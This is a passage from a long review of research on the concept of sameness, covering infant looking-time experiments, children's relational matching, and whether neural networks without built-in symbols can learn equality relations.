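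Hochmann and colleagues suggest that infants may use another discrete representation, repeating a variable, as in "x x", instead of using a symbol for "same". This would capture the sameness of two items, but the infant would have no separate symbol to combine with "not". It would also need more memory as the number of items grew, whereas a single symbol for "all the same" could apply to any number.

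Hochmann (2022) tested this prediction in *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* by measuring 10- to 12-month-olds' pupils, which widen in response to unexpected events. The infants generalised sameness to new sequences when each sequence had four identical syllables, but not when it had five or six. They also failed to generalise when the number of syllables varied. The limit of four is close to usual estimates of working memory capacity.

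The limit fits the repeated variable well but is hard to reconcile with a single symbol for sameness. It is also hard to reconcile with the simpler procedure of holding x in memory and watching for its return, since an infant could use that with a sequence of any length. The limit does not look like the pigeons' sensitivity to variety either, because a sequence of identical syllables has zero entropy whatever its length, and pigeons did better with more items.

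### One pair or several?

Researchers have often cited an experiment by Tyrrell, Stauffer and Snowman (1991) as evidence that infants represent sameness and difference without training. Seven-month-olds saw one pair of toys, either identical or different, and then saw pairs showing both relations. They looked longer at the relation they had not seen.

Ferry and colleagues noticed a problem with how the researchers had averaged the results of the two tests. In the first test, one of the two pairs was the pair the infants had already seen. Only the second test used all new toys. If infants remembered the old pair and preferred anything else, the average could make it seem that they had generalised a relation when they had not.

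To check this, Ferry and colleagues repeated the experiment with 26 infants aged seven or nine months. The 1991 report had left parts of the method unclear, so they followed it as they understood it. Infants who had seen two identical toys spent 70% of their looking time on the new pair in the first test. In the second test, with new toys, they spent 45% on the unfamiliar relation, which was no different from chance. Infants who had first seen two different toys showed no reliable preference in either test. The one positive result therefore required only memory for a particular pair. But the groups had just 11 and 15 infants, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to generalise.

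Infants did better with several examples. In a second experiment, 64 infants watched up to nine presentations drawn from four pairs of toys. The two toys in each pair were identical for some infants and different for others. The infants then looked for 18.3 seconds on average at pairs with the unfamiliar relation and 14.5 seconds at pairs with the familiar one, and 49 of them looked longer at the unfamiliar relation. The preference held when all the toys in the test were new.

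Ferry and colleagues think the infants learned by lining up successive pairs and extracting what they had in common. Drawing attention to individual toys seemed to interfere with this. Before the experiment, the researchers had held up some of the toys one at a time in a playroom. Infants did not show the preference when test pairs contained toys they had seen only in the playroom, but they did when the toys had also appeared in the training pairs. A fully general rule should apply to the playroom-only toys as well, but infants distracted by a toy they recognise might fail to use it.

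Three-month-olds showed the ability only under narrower conditions. In *Comparison within pairs promotes analogical abstraction in three-month-olds*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) first showed infants up to six pairs, expecting more examples to help, but found no evidence of learning. When the researchers alternated just two pairs, the infants generalised to new toys.

This is the opposite of what Katz and Wright found in pigeons and monkeys, whose transfer improved with larger training sets. A likely reason is that three-month-olds have to remember one pair long enough to compare it with the next, and repeating two pairs makes that easier, whereas pigeons had thousands of trials to learn each set. The benefit of variety may therefore depend on how much a learner can remember. Naming a shared relation helps older children learn it, but Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *No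 evidence for language benefits in infant relational learning*, did not find this benefit in infants.

Infants in these experiments seemed to learn "different" as well as "same", which appears to conflict with the toy experiments. To reconcile the results, Hochmann and colleagues suggest that infants who see one pair of different toys after another may simply get used to seeing two toys. A pair of identical toys would then attract their attention because sameness stands out. If so, only the infants trained with identical toys needed to represent a relation.

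Infants may also be responding to how varied a pair looks. Addyman and Mareschal (2010) argued that the same-different concept has perceptual origins. In their experiment, which Ferry and colleagues describe, eight-month-olds looked longer at an unfamiliar relation after seeing up to 19 examples, but four-month-olds did not. Half of the infants had already taken part in another same-different experiment that day, which makes the age difference hard to interpret. Showing two items one after the other, as in the toy experiments, rules out visual symmetry as a cue but not variety, because an infant could register how much the display changes over time.

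### What group averages hide

In Ferry and colleagues' second experiment, 77% of infants looked longer at the unfamiliar relation. This figure is ambiguous in the same way as the nutcrackers' average score. Just over half the infants may have learned the relation fully while the rest looked longer at one or the other by chance, or all of them may have had a weak preference for the unfamiliar one.

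The near-unanimous result in Marcus's first experiment, where 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, doesn't settle the matter either. The experiment's statistics imply that about nine in ten would do so if infants' preferences varied smoothly around the average. An average preference of zero could also hide learning if some infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern and others the familiar one. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for another large project, notes that researchers still poorly understand what determines these preferences.

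Looking time is also a poor guide to the form of one infant's knowledge, because the size of the difference depends on interest as well as knowledge. An infant with a discrete rule could look only slightly longer at a violation because it was tired or not very interested, while an infant with a weak sense of likeness could look much longer because it was strongly drawn to novelty. Continuous differences in looking time can therefore reflect a discrete representation.

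First looks in the toy task are closer to a choice, but each infant gives very few of them. Seven-month-olds had four "same" test trials and looked to one side or the other on 58% of them, an average of just over two trials each. An infant who guessed on two trials would get both right a quarter of the time.

Testing more infants would make the group averages more precise but would not show whether any one infant's knowledge is all-or-none. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples alone cannot fix the limits of current methods. To see whether accuracy rose gradually or jumped, an experimenter would need many responses from each infant, preferably during training as well as afterwards. These are difficult to collect because infants lose interest. In the Dutch replication, looking time fell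 by about a fifth of a second with each test trial. One way to get more responses is to test the same infants again on another day. *Brief Report* describes 86 infants from the ManyBabies project who did the syllable task twice, six months apart, but it found no evidence that they had learned the pattern.

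## Do children and adults need an explicit idea of sameness?

Unlike infants, preschool children can make a dozen or more choices in one session and explain them, so experimenters can check whether a group's average comes from a few children who have grasped the relation and many who have not. Relational matching has produced the best evidence that people acquire a discrete idea of sameness.

### Perfect scores and chance scores

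In 2017, Hochmann and colleagues tested 100 children aged three to six, most of them at a museum in Boston. One puppet liked cards with two identical symbols, and another liked cards with two different ones. The child saw a card that a puppet liked and chose which of two new cards the puppet would also like. Correct choices earned stickers, and the experimenter corrected wrong ones. Over as many as 24 trials, three-year-olds averaged 48% correct, four-year-olds 54%, five-year-olds 67% and six-year-olds 83%. The two younger groups were at chance despite the feedback. Adults in the United States pass relational matching without training.

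A second experiment dropped the puppets and gave children eight trials with correction, then eight without. On the uncorrected trials, four-year-olds scored 54% and five-year-olds 71%. Seven of the 24 five-year-olds got all eight right, while the other 17 averaged 60%, which was not reliably above chance. When asked to explain their last two choices, children with perfect scores mentioned the relation 94% of the time, usually with the words "same" and "different", while the other children never mentioned it. Children did as well on the corrected trials as on the uncorrected ones, so those who succeeded had apparently understood the task almost at once.

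This looks like a discrete step. If all 24 five-year-olds had been equally able, with a 71% chance of being right on each trial, only one or two would have had perfect scores. But the split is not entirely clean, because a child with seven of eight right counted as unsuccessful, and in a later experiment two such children explained their choices by the relation. The unsuccessful children also averaged 60%, so some may have had a weak ability.

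### Variety or relation?

Hochmann and colleagues also asked whether young children match by entropy, as baboons seem to. A child who does should manage displays of 16 icons (0 or 4 bits) but fail with pairs (0 or 1 bit). The same child should also fail with 16-icon displays that differ by only 1 bit, such as 16 identical icons and 13 identical icons plus three odd ones. The researchers tested 24 children of each age in each experiment, with these results on trials without feedback:

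| Test | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, after training with pairs | not tested | 54% | 71% |
| 16 icons, 0 or 4 bits | 66% | 86% | not tested |
| Pairs, after training with 16 icons (0 or 4 bits) | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| 16 icons, 0 or 1 bit | 52% | 65% | not tested |
| Pairs, after training with 16 icons (0 or 1 bit) | 49% | 67% | not tested |

Three-year-olds behaved as the entropy account predicts, while four-year-olds' results were mixed. In the task with entropies of 0 and 4 bits, 13 four-year-olds had perfect scores. Seven of these also matched nearly every mixture of repeated and odd icons to the all-different card, as a strict rule about identity requires. Children without perfect scores chose the all-different card more often as the mixtures became more varied. Hochmann and colleagues conclude that younger children rely on a continuous measure close to entropy, and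 that a growing number of older children use the relation.

They suggest that three-year-olds fail with pairs partly because they cannot easily tell 0 bits from 1 bit. But failing to match by a property is weak evidence of failing to perceive it. In an experiment described below, only four of 24 four-year-olds matched single figures by size without correction, although the large figures were at least three times as tall as the small ones.

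The adult data are harder to interpret than the children's. Of 98 adults who matched 16-icon displays, 29% treated nearly all mixtures as different, and the other 71% shifted gradually. Hochmann and colleagues argue that even the gradual group was not using entropy, because by Weber's law its responses should have changed most between no odd icons and four, but they changed most between four and eight. They overlook where a person sets the threshold between same and different. Four odd icons give 1.3 bits of entropy and eight give 2.5, so someone with a noisy sense of variety and a threshold near 2 bits would also change most between four and eight.

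The adults' explanations don't settle the matter either. Most mentioned sameness or difference, and about a fifth mentioned variety, but adults who sorted categorically mentioned variety as often as those who sorted gradually. The researchers accept that the adults were describing a difference between the cards that was consistent with their choice but may not have been the reason for it. The same could be true of some children.

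### What a word might do

Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, theorizes that the words matter because hearing "same" said of two socks, and later of two spoons, gives a child a reason to compare the pairs and notice what they share. With the word, the child can then remember that relation as a unit and recall it when new things appear. The word also simplifies the task, as plastic tokens may have done for Premack's chimpanzees, because the child can match one label to another instead of comparing six items.

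Christie and Gentner (2014) tested the theory by teaching children to label pairs. Three-year-olds learned the labels after 11 pairs on average and then passed a version of relational matching in which the sample was always a same pair. Nearly all the two-year-olds failed to learn the labels within 24 pairs, and they failed the matching test too. In another experiment, the experimenter called the sample pair a "truffet" and asked which other card was a truffet. Children as young as two and a half chose the card with the same pair.

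These results show that labels help, but not how. The made-up word may have led children to represent the relation for the first time, or it may have drawn their attention to a relation they already represented. Because the sample was always a pair of identical items, a child could also succeed by always choosing the pair with identical items, without matching one relation to another.

In 2026, Shivaram, Shao and colleagues removed that shortcut in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*. They gave 79 four-year-olds eight trials with no training or feedback. Some children saw only same samples, some saw only different samples, and some saw four of each. The groups averaged 67%, 66% and 68% correct, all reliably above chance. Their effect sizes (Wilcoxon's r) were 0.48, 0.64 and 0.57, where 0.5 conventionally counts as large. In a second experiment, 31 four-year-olds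 had 16 trials with both kinds of sample and averaged 72%, with an effect size of 0.62.

So four-year-olds can pass a task that others of their age had failed even with feedback. The shapes may explain the difference. Shivaram and colleagues used familiar circles, squares and triangles throughout, while the earlier experiments used new and often complicated figures on every trial. Shivaram and colleagues also excluded children who failed any of three simple matching trials. In the second experiment this removed ten of 41 children, which probably raised the average score.

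After the test, each child explained two choices. In the second experiment, children who used "same" or "different" in both explanations had scored 98%, and those who used neither word had scored 58%. After adjustment for age and sex, the difference was 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24 to 65). In the first experiment, the scores were 79% and 64%, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The paper's abstract reports a link between using these words and scoring higher in both experiments, but only the second gives strong evidence for it.

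Even there, the children used the words after making their choices. A child who has worked out the relation will find it easier to talk about, so success could have led to the words rather than the other way around. In both experiments, some children did well without using either word, and others used the words but did badly. Hochmann and colleagues report that virtually all English-speaking four-year-olds understand "same" and "different", yet most of the four-year-olds they tested failed with pairs, so something besides knowing the words must lead a child to apply them.

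### What children expect to matter

That missing element may be an expectation about what counts as a match. In the training experiment from the first section, Kroupin and Carey (2022, *You cannot find what you are not looking for*) gave four-year-olds eight trials of ordinary matching before eight trials of relational matching.

For one group, each card in the first task showed either one figure or three, and the right choice had the same number as the sample. For another, each card showed one large or one small figure, and size was the key. A third group matched identical figures. After a mistake, the experimenter explained the right answer, for example by pointing out that both cards had three pictures. Each group had 24 children, as did a fourth group that had no training:

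| Training | Correct relational matches | Children with 7 or 8 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1 |
| Number | 64% | 7 |
| Size | 66% | 5 |
| Identity | 54% | 2 |

Only the number and size groups scored reliably above chance. As the first section explained, the training is very unlikely to have taught these children what sameness is. Kroupin and Carey add that eight trials are too few to increase a child's memory capacity.

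Kroupin and Carey think the children start by looking for matches in shape or colour. No card in relational matching has the same shapes as the sample, but a child can settle for a partial match, such as two cards that both contain something pointy. Number and size training discourages this habit because such matches are often wrong. Identity training rewards it, and 21 of the 24 children in that group made no mistakes. In another experiment they describe, the items differed only in size, so partial matches in shape or colour gave no reason to prefer either card, and four-year-olds passed relational matching without training.

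To show the similar effect in adults described earlier, Kroupin and Carey had to add a tempting alternative. After seeing AA, a person could choose BB, which shares the relation, or AC, which shares an item. Without training, adults chose the relation only about half the time. Even a task with no right answer made them choose the relation more often, if they could try matching by shape and colour and find that neither worked.

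The children's data have two weaknesses. First, Kroupin and Carey did not compare the three trained groups with one another, although each did reliably better than the untrained children, who had scored below chance. Judging from the published statistics, the 10-point gap between number and identity training could easily be due to chance, and the 12-point gap between size and identity training is borderline significant. Second, the three figures on a card in the number task were identical, so some children may have learned to match "three of the same". This can't explain the size group's results, because their cards had only one figure each.

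Most children still failed after training. They may have needed more help to drop their old habit, or they may have lacked a usable representation of the relation, as Kroupin and Carey acknowledge.

### Toddlers who succeed and three-year-olds who fail

Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik tested toddlers with a toy box that lights up when the right objects are on top. For some toddlers, two identical blocks worked and two different blocks did not, while for others it was the reverse. After two demonstrations, children as young as 18 months chose the correct one of two new pairs when the experimenter asked them to make the box go. Walker and Gopnik did not find the improvement with age that we would expect if children lacked the same-different relation until they learned words for it.

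Walker, Bridgers and Gopnik (2016) then found that children of 18 to 30 months passed such a test while three-year-olds failed. Walker and colleagues suggest that by three, children have learned that particular kinds of object usually cause things to happen, and that this belief keeps them from considering a relation as the cause. Three-year-olds did better when extra evidence ruled out the individual objects as causes, or when the experimenter asked them for explanations.

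This decline does not seem universal. Carstensen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that three-year-olds in China passed the test that American three-year-olds failed, and that Chinese children improved steadily from toddlerhood. When the evidence fitted both a particular object and a relation, the Chinese children tended to choose the relation and the American children the object. The result suggests that a child's surroundings help set these expectations, though it does not show whether the cause is language, parenting or something else.

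Kroupin and Carey point out that the toy-box test is easier than relational matching. A toddler only has to learn "choose same" or "choose different", and could do so by responding to how varied a pair looks. The toddlers' success therefore doesn't show that they could compare two relations. The later failure is more informative, because three-year-olds are unlikely to have lost the ability to tell identical blocks from different ones.

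### Finding the relation under a memory load

Adults can also miss the relation. In one experiment, university students did the polygon task that macaques had failed. The correct pair in this task looks almost exactly like the sample at first, then gradually loses that resemblance. On each trial, students also saw two digits that differed in value and printed size, and later had to report which was higher in value or larger in print. One group answered before the polygons appeared. The other had to remember the digits while matching the polygons.

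Of the 53 students without the load, 43 kept matching correctly until the resemblance was gone, compared with only 25 of the 51 with the load. The rest stalled, many at about the level where the resemblance becomes too faint to use. Even the best students without the load slowed briefly near that point. Those who got past it went on matching accurately, with or without the load. Memory seems to matter much more for discovering the relation than for using it afterwards.

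The procedure exaggerates the effect somewhat. The computer reduced the resemblance only while a student was doing well on both tasks, so some students in the load group may have stalled because they forgot the digits. A second experiment, with 40 students in each group, avoided this by reducing the resemblance every three trials regardless of performance. Both groups then matched equally well, at about 90% overall. But around the point where each student's matching was worst, students with the load were right about the digits 84% of the time, compared with 94% for the others. Many had apparently neglected the digits while they looked for a new way to match.

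The experimenters conclude that people find the relation by deliberately testing hypotheses, using a mental system separate from the one that judges likeness. A sudden change of strategy that takes up memory is consistent with a rule. But the experiment shows only how people came to use the relation, not whether they represent it as a symbol or as a quantity.

### How a gradual change can look like a sudden one

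A small model shows how a graded account could produce children who score either at chance or perfectly. Suppose a child gives each choice card a score:

score = w × (likeness to the sample in relation) + (1 − w) × (likeness to the sample in shape)

Here w is the weight the child gives to the relation, from 0 to 1. For simplicity, suppose that the correct card scores 1 for relation and the other card 0, and that on each trial one card, picked at random, scores 1 for shape and the other 0. When shape favours the correct card, the child is right whatever the weight. When shape favours the wrong card, the correct card scores w and the wrong one 1 − w, so the child is right only if w is above 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore raises the child's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

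The likeness in relation could be continuous, as in the earlier model of an animal that matches pairs by how much their items differ. Hearing the word "same" might raise w, and so might eight trials in which shape proves unreliable. Simpler shapes could help by reducing the influence of partial matches. Adults under a memory load might not notice that w needs to change. A defender of symbols can use the same equation with a strict yes or no for the relation and predict the same scores. The two versions would make different predictions only if the experimenter varied how much the items in a pair differ. The tests described here nearly always used items that were either identical or plainly different.

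## Can a network without built-in symbols learn equality?

The designer of a neural network knows everything it starts with, but nobody knows this about a child or a pigeon. If a network with no built-in symbol for equality learns to judge whether entirely new items are the same, then transfer to new items doesn't require such a symbol. Marcus argued in 1998 that the networks psychologists were using could not make that transfer, and he was right about networks that coded their items in certain ways.

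These networks consist of layers of simple units. The input units hold numbers that describe the items, and the output units give the response, with one or more hidden layers between them. Each connection between units multiplies the number passing through it by a weight. The weights start at random values. After each training example, a procedure called backpropagation compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

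### Marcus's argument

Marcus trained a network with ten input units and ten output units to copy strings of ten binary digits. After training on all 1,024 strings, it copied them correctly. When he trained it only on strings ending in 0, it failed on strings ending in 1. For example, it turned ten 1s into nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate or adding hidden units and layers did not help.

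The failure occurs because backpropagation calculates the change in each weight by multiplying several quantities, including the activity of the unit that the connection comes from. If an input unit stays at zero throughout training, its weights therefore keep their random starting values. Similarly, the weights leading to an output unit change only in response to that unit's own errors, so learning to copy nine digits doesn't prepare the network to copy the tenth.

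A localist code gives every item its own unit, so every new item is like the tenth digit. Marcus showed this with a network trained to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". People complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but the network did not. It still failed after training on sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket", so the problem was not simply that the word was unfamiliar.

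The same reasoning applies to the same-different task. Suppose that item i sends the weights uᵢ to the hidden layer when it comes first in a pair, and vᵢ when it comes second. For two new items, k and m, the hidden layer receives:

- uₖ + vₖ for the identical pair (k, k)
- uₖ + vₘ for the different pair (k, m)

Both vₖ and vₘ are random numbers set before training, so the network has no basis for treating the two pairs differently. It could classify a million training pairs perfectly and still perform at chance on new ones. Some training methods shrink unused weights towards zero, but that only makes the network treat all new pairs alike.

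Geiger and colleagues accept this argument and extend it to codes that have an on-off unit for each property. A network trained on red squares and blue circles can handle a blue square, because training adjusted the weights for "blue" and "square". But if it has never received a triangle, the weights from the "triangle" unit are still random.

But Marcus's argument depends on units that stay at zero. If each item is instead a vector, or list of numbers, such as (0.3, 0.7), and every unit is active for practically every item, then each training example adjusts the weights that new items will use. This holds even for random vectors, which carry no more information about how items resemble one another than localist codes do. Such vectors remove Marcus's reason why the network must fail, but they don't guarantee that it will learn equality rather than something else that fits the examples.

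### The replies of 1999

Marcus and colleagues reported in their 1999 infant study that a network that predicted the next syllable could not extend the patterns to new syllables. Other researchers soon built networks that could, at least by some measures. Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to detect whether each syllable repeated the one before, and then to tell ABA from ABB. Altmann and Dienes let part of their network keep learning during the test. Negishi and Shultz coded syllables with continuous numbers, and others built in units that detect repetition.

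Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, replied that the networks that truly succeeded all relied on an operation that applies to every possible item. In his view, these networks implemented rules and were not alternatives to them. For Seidenberg and Elman's network, the operation was in the teacher, a program that returned 1 if two syllables matched and 0 if they did not.

Altmann and Dienes's network had no such operation, but Marcus argued that it had not really learned the pattern. After being trained on ABA strings and then given "wo fe wo", it favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. Infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as if that string broke the pattern. But this is weak evidence against the network, because later studies have had a lot of trouble repeating the original infant result.

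In *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, Alhama and Zuidema (2019) reject the objection about the teacher, arguing that a rule that generates the feedback is not a rule inside the network. That seems right, since an experimenter who rewards a pigeon for correct choices also follows a rule. But they find other faults in the replies. Seidenberg and Elman's network received feedback on both patterns, while each infant heard only one pattern before the test and got no feedback. Vilcu and Hadley showed that Shultz's network failed with numbers outside the range it had trained on. Alhama and Zuidema considered the debate still unsettled after twenty years.

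Geiger and colleagues think the negative conclusions resulted from how items were encoded. The networks in the debate had encoded items by their identity or by interpretable features, such as voicing, rather than by random vectors.

### A network that measures difference

The very small network from the first section shows in more detail how vectors can represent equality. Geiger and colleagues chose its weights by hand. Its input is two items, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). Its four hidden units compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Adding the four outputs gives the total difference between the items:

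s = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

This sum is the network's score for "different", while its score for "same" is always 0. A standard formula, softmax, turns the two scores into outputs that add up to 1:

output for "different" = eˢ / (eˢ + 1)

The results for three pairs are as follows:

| First item | Second item | s | Output for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.52 |
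| (0.3, 0.7) | (−0.5, 0.2) | 1.3 | 0.79 |

The network's output is exactly 0.5 when the items are identical and higher whenever they differ. If we count 0.5 as "same" and anything higher as "different", the network classifies every possible pair of vectors correctly, so a graded quantity can represent an exact relation.

The slightest noise would break an exact tie, so a more practical network would classify a pair as "same" whenever s is below some small threshold, say 0.05. It would be right about all three pairs in the table, but it would wrongly classify (0.3, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.68) as "same" because they differ by only 0.02.

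Geiger and colleagues prove that networks of this type cannot avoid such errors unless ties count as "same". Because the outputs change continuously with the inputs, a network that scores "same" above "different" for an identical pair must also do so for pairs that are close enough to identical. The designer can make the threshold for telling two items apart as small as they like, but not zero. This is the threshold model from the first section without the noise. Errors on nearly identical pairs don't by themselves count against a symbolic rule, since a learner that has such a rule can still misperceive the items.

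Marcus had accepted that networks can represent such functions. He claimed that networks could not learn them from a realistic set of examples, so the hand-built network does not refute his claim.

### Four experiments on learning

To test that claim, Geiger and colleagues trained networks that started with random weights, and tested them on items that had not appeared in training. They used three tasks, and tried two ways of learning the hardest one:

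| Task | Network | Training needed for high accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Simple equality | One hidden layer | Upwards of 1,000 examples |
| ABA sequences | Recurrent, with a memory for earlier items | Tens of thousands of examples, including repeats |
| Hierarchical equality | Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 examples |
| Hierarchical equality after simple equality | One trained network used three times | Up to 2,000 further examples |

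In the first experiment, the network received two vectors of ten numbers each and learned to classify the pair as same or different. Its accuracy on new items rose above chance almost immediately. Its results on training items and new items were very similar, which amounts to full transfer. The network learned faster when the researchers first adjusted the vectors. They did this by training another network to sort the items by up to ten yes-or-no properties, similar to being blue or having four sides.

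No pair appeared twice in training, so each additional example also added variety. Katz and Wright separated the effect of variety from that of practice by keeping some pigeons on eight pictures, but this experiment cannot separate them. The published curves also average 20 runs, so they could hide sudden improvements in individual networks, as the group average could for the nutcrackers.

The second experiment used one of the infants' patterns, ABA. In the 1999 debate, critics had objected to training networks on strings that broke the pattern, because infants hear only strings that follow it. Geiger and colleagues therefore used only correct sequences. They trained the network to predict each next item in all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items. The network predicted a vector, and the researchers counted the item with the closest vector as its choice, so it could choose items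 it had never encountered. Given a new item x, it had to produce any other item and then x again. The network quickly became nearly perfect on the training sequences but needed far more training to do well with new items.

This experiment is closer to Marcus's main concern than the first one. He focused on functions such as copying, in which every new input needs a new output. A same-different judgement has only two possible outputs, and Marcus drew no conclusion about such functions because it is harder to be certain what mechanism computes them. In the ABA task, the network had to reproduce an item that was not in its training data, but an approximate copy was enough if it was closer to the right vector than to any other.

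The method may not extend easily to language. When several items could come next, a network that learns this way tends to predict their average. This is not a problem in the middle of an ABA sequence, where any item except A is correct. But Marcus had objected that codes with shared units cannot clearly represent several possibilities at once. After "cats chase", for example, the average of the vectors for "mice" and "dogs" might be closest to the vector for an unrelated word.

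In the third experiment, the network judged whether two pairs showed the same relation. Geiger and colleagues call this hierarchical equality, and like relational matching, it requires comparing two comparisons. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples. Adding a second hidden layer, which could help the network judge each pair before comparing the results, reduced this to a little over 20,000. With adjusted vectors it needed more than 10,000. These totals are similar to the numbers of trials the successful baboons needed, but this is probably a coincidence, since one extra layer made such a large difference.

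In the fourth experiment, Geiger and colleagues took a network that had learned only simple equality and applied it to the first pair, to the second pair, and then to the two resulting patterns of hidden activity. The network performed above chance on the hierarchical task before any training on it, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. The researchers compare this to how earlier training helped the chimpanzees and crows.

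The result without further training is weaker than it sounds, because the network did well when one pair was the same and the other was different, but badly when both pairs showed the same relation. The hand-built network helps to explain why. In the earlier table, the two pairs of different items produce the hidden activity patterns (0, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0). The total difference between these patterns is 1.2, so a network that compared them would be comparing how the items in each pair differ, and would output "different" even though both pairs contain different items.

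The trained network also did badly when both pairs were "same", so its hidden activity probably still reflected the particular items rather than only whether each pair matched, which is what relational matching requires. A little more training largely corrected this, although the network still did worst when both pairs were "different". Its rapid learning is therefore better evidence that the earlier training helped than its score before this extra training.

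### Conditions for the networks' success

Geiger and colleagues tried many network sizes, learning rates and other settings, and their main results come from the best combination in each experiment. This is a reasonable way to test whether such networks can succeed at all, but the amount of training they needed is a poor estimate of what a typical network would need, let alone an animal.

The researchers also joined the parts of the fourth network by hand, and they acknowledge that this builds in the structure of the task, so the network does not have to learn it. A child or a crow would have to discover that the task calls for three comparisons. Kroupin and Carey's training experiment with four-year-olds suggests that this discovery may be much of the difficulty.

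The experiments also left out perception. Each item had its own vector, identical each time it appeared, whereas an animal has to recognise two pictures as the same even though its eyes never receive quite the same pattern of light twice. Networks that start from images have a mixed record. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) cites several studies that found severe shortcomings, while *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks.

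The networks also needed far more data than infants get. Infants in the 1999 experiment heard 48 strings, while the ABA network needed at least 200 times as many. This gap matters less now that the large replication has found no evidence that infants learn the pattern from so little exposure. Geiger and colleagues suggest that evolution and everyday perception may "pretrain" infants and animals, much as earlier training helped the networks. But adjusting the vectors in advance did not speed up learning in the ABA experiment, so their results don't show that pretraining would close the gap.

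### Did the networks learn symbols?

Geiger and colleagues accept that their networks may have learned symbols in some sense. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a network that has learned hierarchical equality implements a symbolic procedure. The procedure judges whether the items in each pair are the same, then checks whether the two judgements agree. Each judgement is spread across many units, so researchers have to redescribe the activity of those units to find it.

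Marcus could accept this result, because he had already written that some networks implement rules rather than eliminate them. If each input unit connects only to the matching output unit, with a weight of 1, the network is wired essentially like a computer circuit that copies data. By that standard, the hand-built network is a circuit for comparing two variables, because its two sets of input units are the variables and it does the same subtraction for each position in the vectors.

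This reply keeps the idea of a symbolic rule but gives up an important part of the original argument. In 1998, Marcus concluded that only a system with innate machinery for handling symbols could extend universal relations to new items. Geiger and colleagues gave their first network separate places for the two items, but it learned to compare them from examples. If that comparison counts as a symbolic rule, a general learning procedure can produce one.

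Marcus's argument about two kinds of new item is harder to answer. An item is inside the training space if all its feature values appeared in training, even if the combination is new. He argues that networks will fail on items outside that space. He defined the space for on-off features, but a similar question arises for vectors. Geiger and colleagues tested their networks on new vectors, but these were the same kind of random vector as the training items. If one position had been zero in every training vector, the network would have had no way to learn that a difference in that position matters. Geiger and colleagues agree that leaving a whole dimension out of training limits generalisation.

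People seem to generalize more freely. Marcus noted that people who learn to turn "W X H" into "H X W" can also reverse a row of unfamiliar squiggles. He accepted that a well-chosen code might place every possible item inside the training space, but argued that the code, not the network, would then explain the success. This is a fair point, and supporters of the graded account must explain where such codes come from. But a symbolic rule also works only if perception supplies items in a form that can be compared.

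The networks' dependence on familiar dimensions may be an advantage of the graded account when it is applied to animals. It could help explain why the chickadees did not transfer what they had learned to pitches outside the training ranges, which a rule that applied to any sound would not predict.

Doumas and Martin (2021), in *A model for learning structured representations of similarity and relative magnitude*, take a position between the two accounts. When their model compares an apple with a fire engine, the units for shared features become about twice as active as the others. This contrast between strong and weak activity signals sameness and difference for any two items. Doumas and Martin liken this signal to the entropy that Wasserman and his colleagues studied, and think it is enough for simple same-different tasks.

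They argue that for harder problems, a learner also needs a separate representation of the relation that it can attach to any items. Their model, DORA, forms such representations by comparing examples, and uses the order in which units fire to track which item has which role. In DORA, symbols therefore develop from graded signals and don't have to be innate. But DORA starts with specialised machinery for comparing items and controlling when units fire, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary network would develop such symbols.

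## What makes a network learn the relation rather than surface detail?

A network can often get its training pairs right without comparing the items, either by memorising the pairs or by responding to a feature that the "same" pairs happen to share. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard University develop a theory of when a network will instead learn a comparison that also works for new items.

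Tong and Pehlevan's task is close to the simple equality task in the previous section. Each item is a vector of n random numbers, though they call it a symbol. They draw L items before training and use them to make all the training pairs, half same and half different. Every test pair contains newly drawn items, so test accuracy measures transfer.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, as in the hand-built network of the previous section. The network adds up the weighted outputs of these units to get a score, and answers "same" if the score is positive.

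### Rich and lazy learning

Learning richness is how much a network's internal representations change during training. Tong and Pehlevan control it with a number, γ, that divides the network's score. If γ is tiny, the division magnifies the score, so minute changes to the weights are enough to fit the training pairs. The hidden units then stay almost as random as they were at the start, which is called lazy learning. If γ is 1, the weights have to change a lot and the hidden units adapt to the task, which is called rich learning. Values of γ in between produce intermediate degrees of richness.

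Tong and Pehlevan look for three marks of what they call conceptual behaviour. The network should develop internal representations of sameness and difference, learn from few different items, and stay equally accurate when details that don't affect the right answer change. In their main task the irrelevant detail is the vectors' length, n, since two vectors of any length can be the same or different. A network with none of these marks shows perceptual behaviour. A mixture is possible in principle, but they did not find one.

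### How weights can detect sameness

A network with only four hidden units, whose weights Tong and Pehlevan chose by hand, shows what a conceptual solution could look like. Two of the units have parallel weights, which treat both items alike. The other two have opposed weights, which count one item positively and the other negatively. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the numbers in the two items, the network's score is:

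score = |S₁ + S₂| − ρ |S₁ − S₂|

The parallel units produce the first term and the opposed units produce the second. The number ρ sets how heavily the opposed units count. With ρ = 10, two of the pairs from the previous section come out as follows:

- For (0.3, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.7), both sums are 1. The score is 2 − 0 = 2, so the answer is "same".
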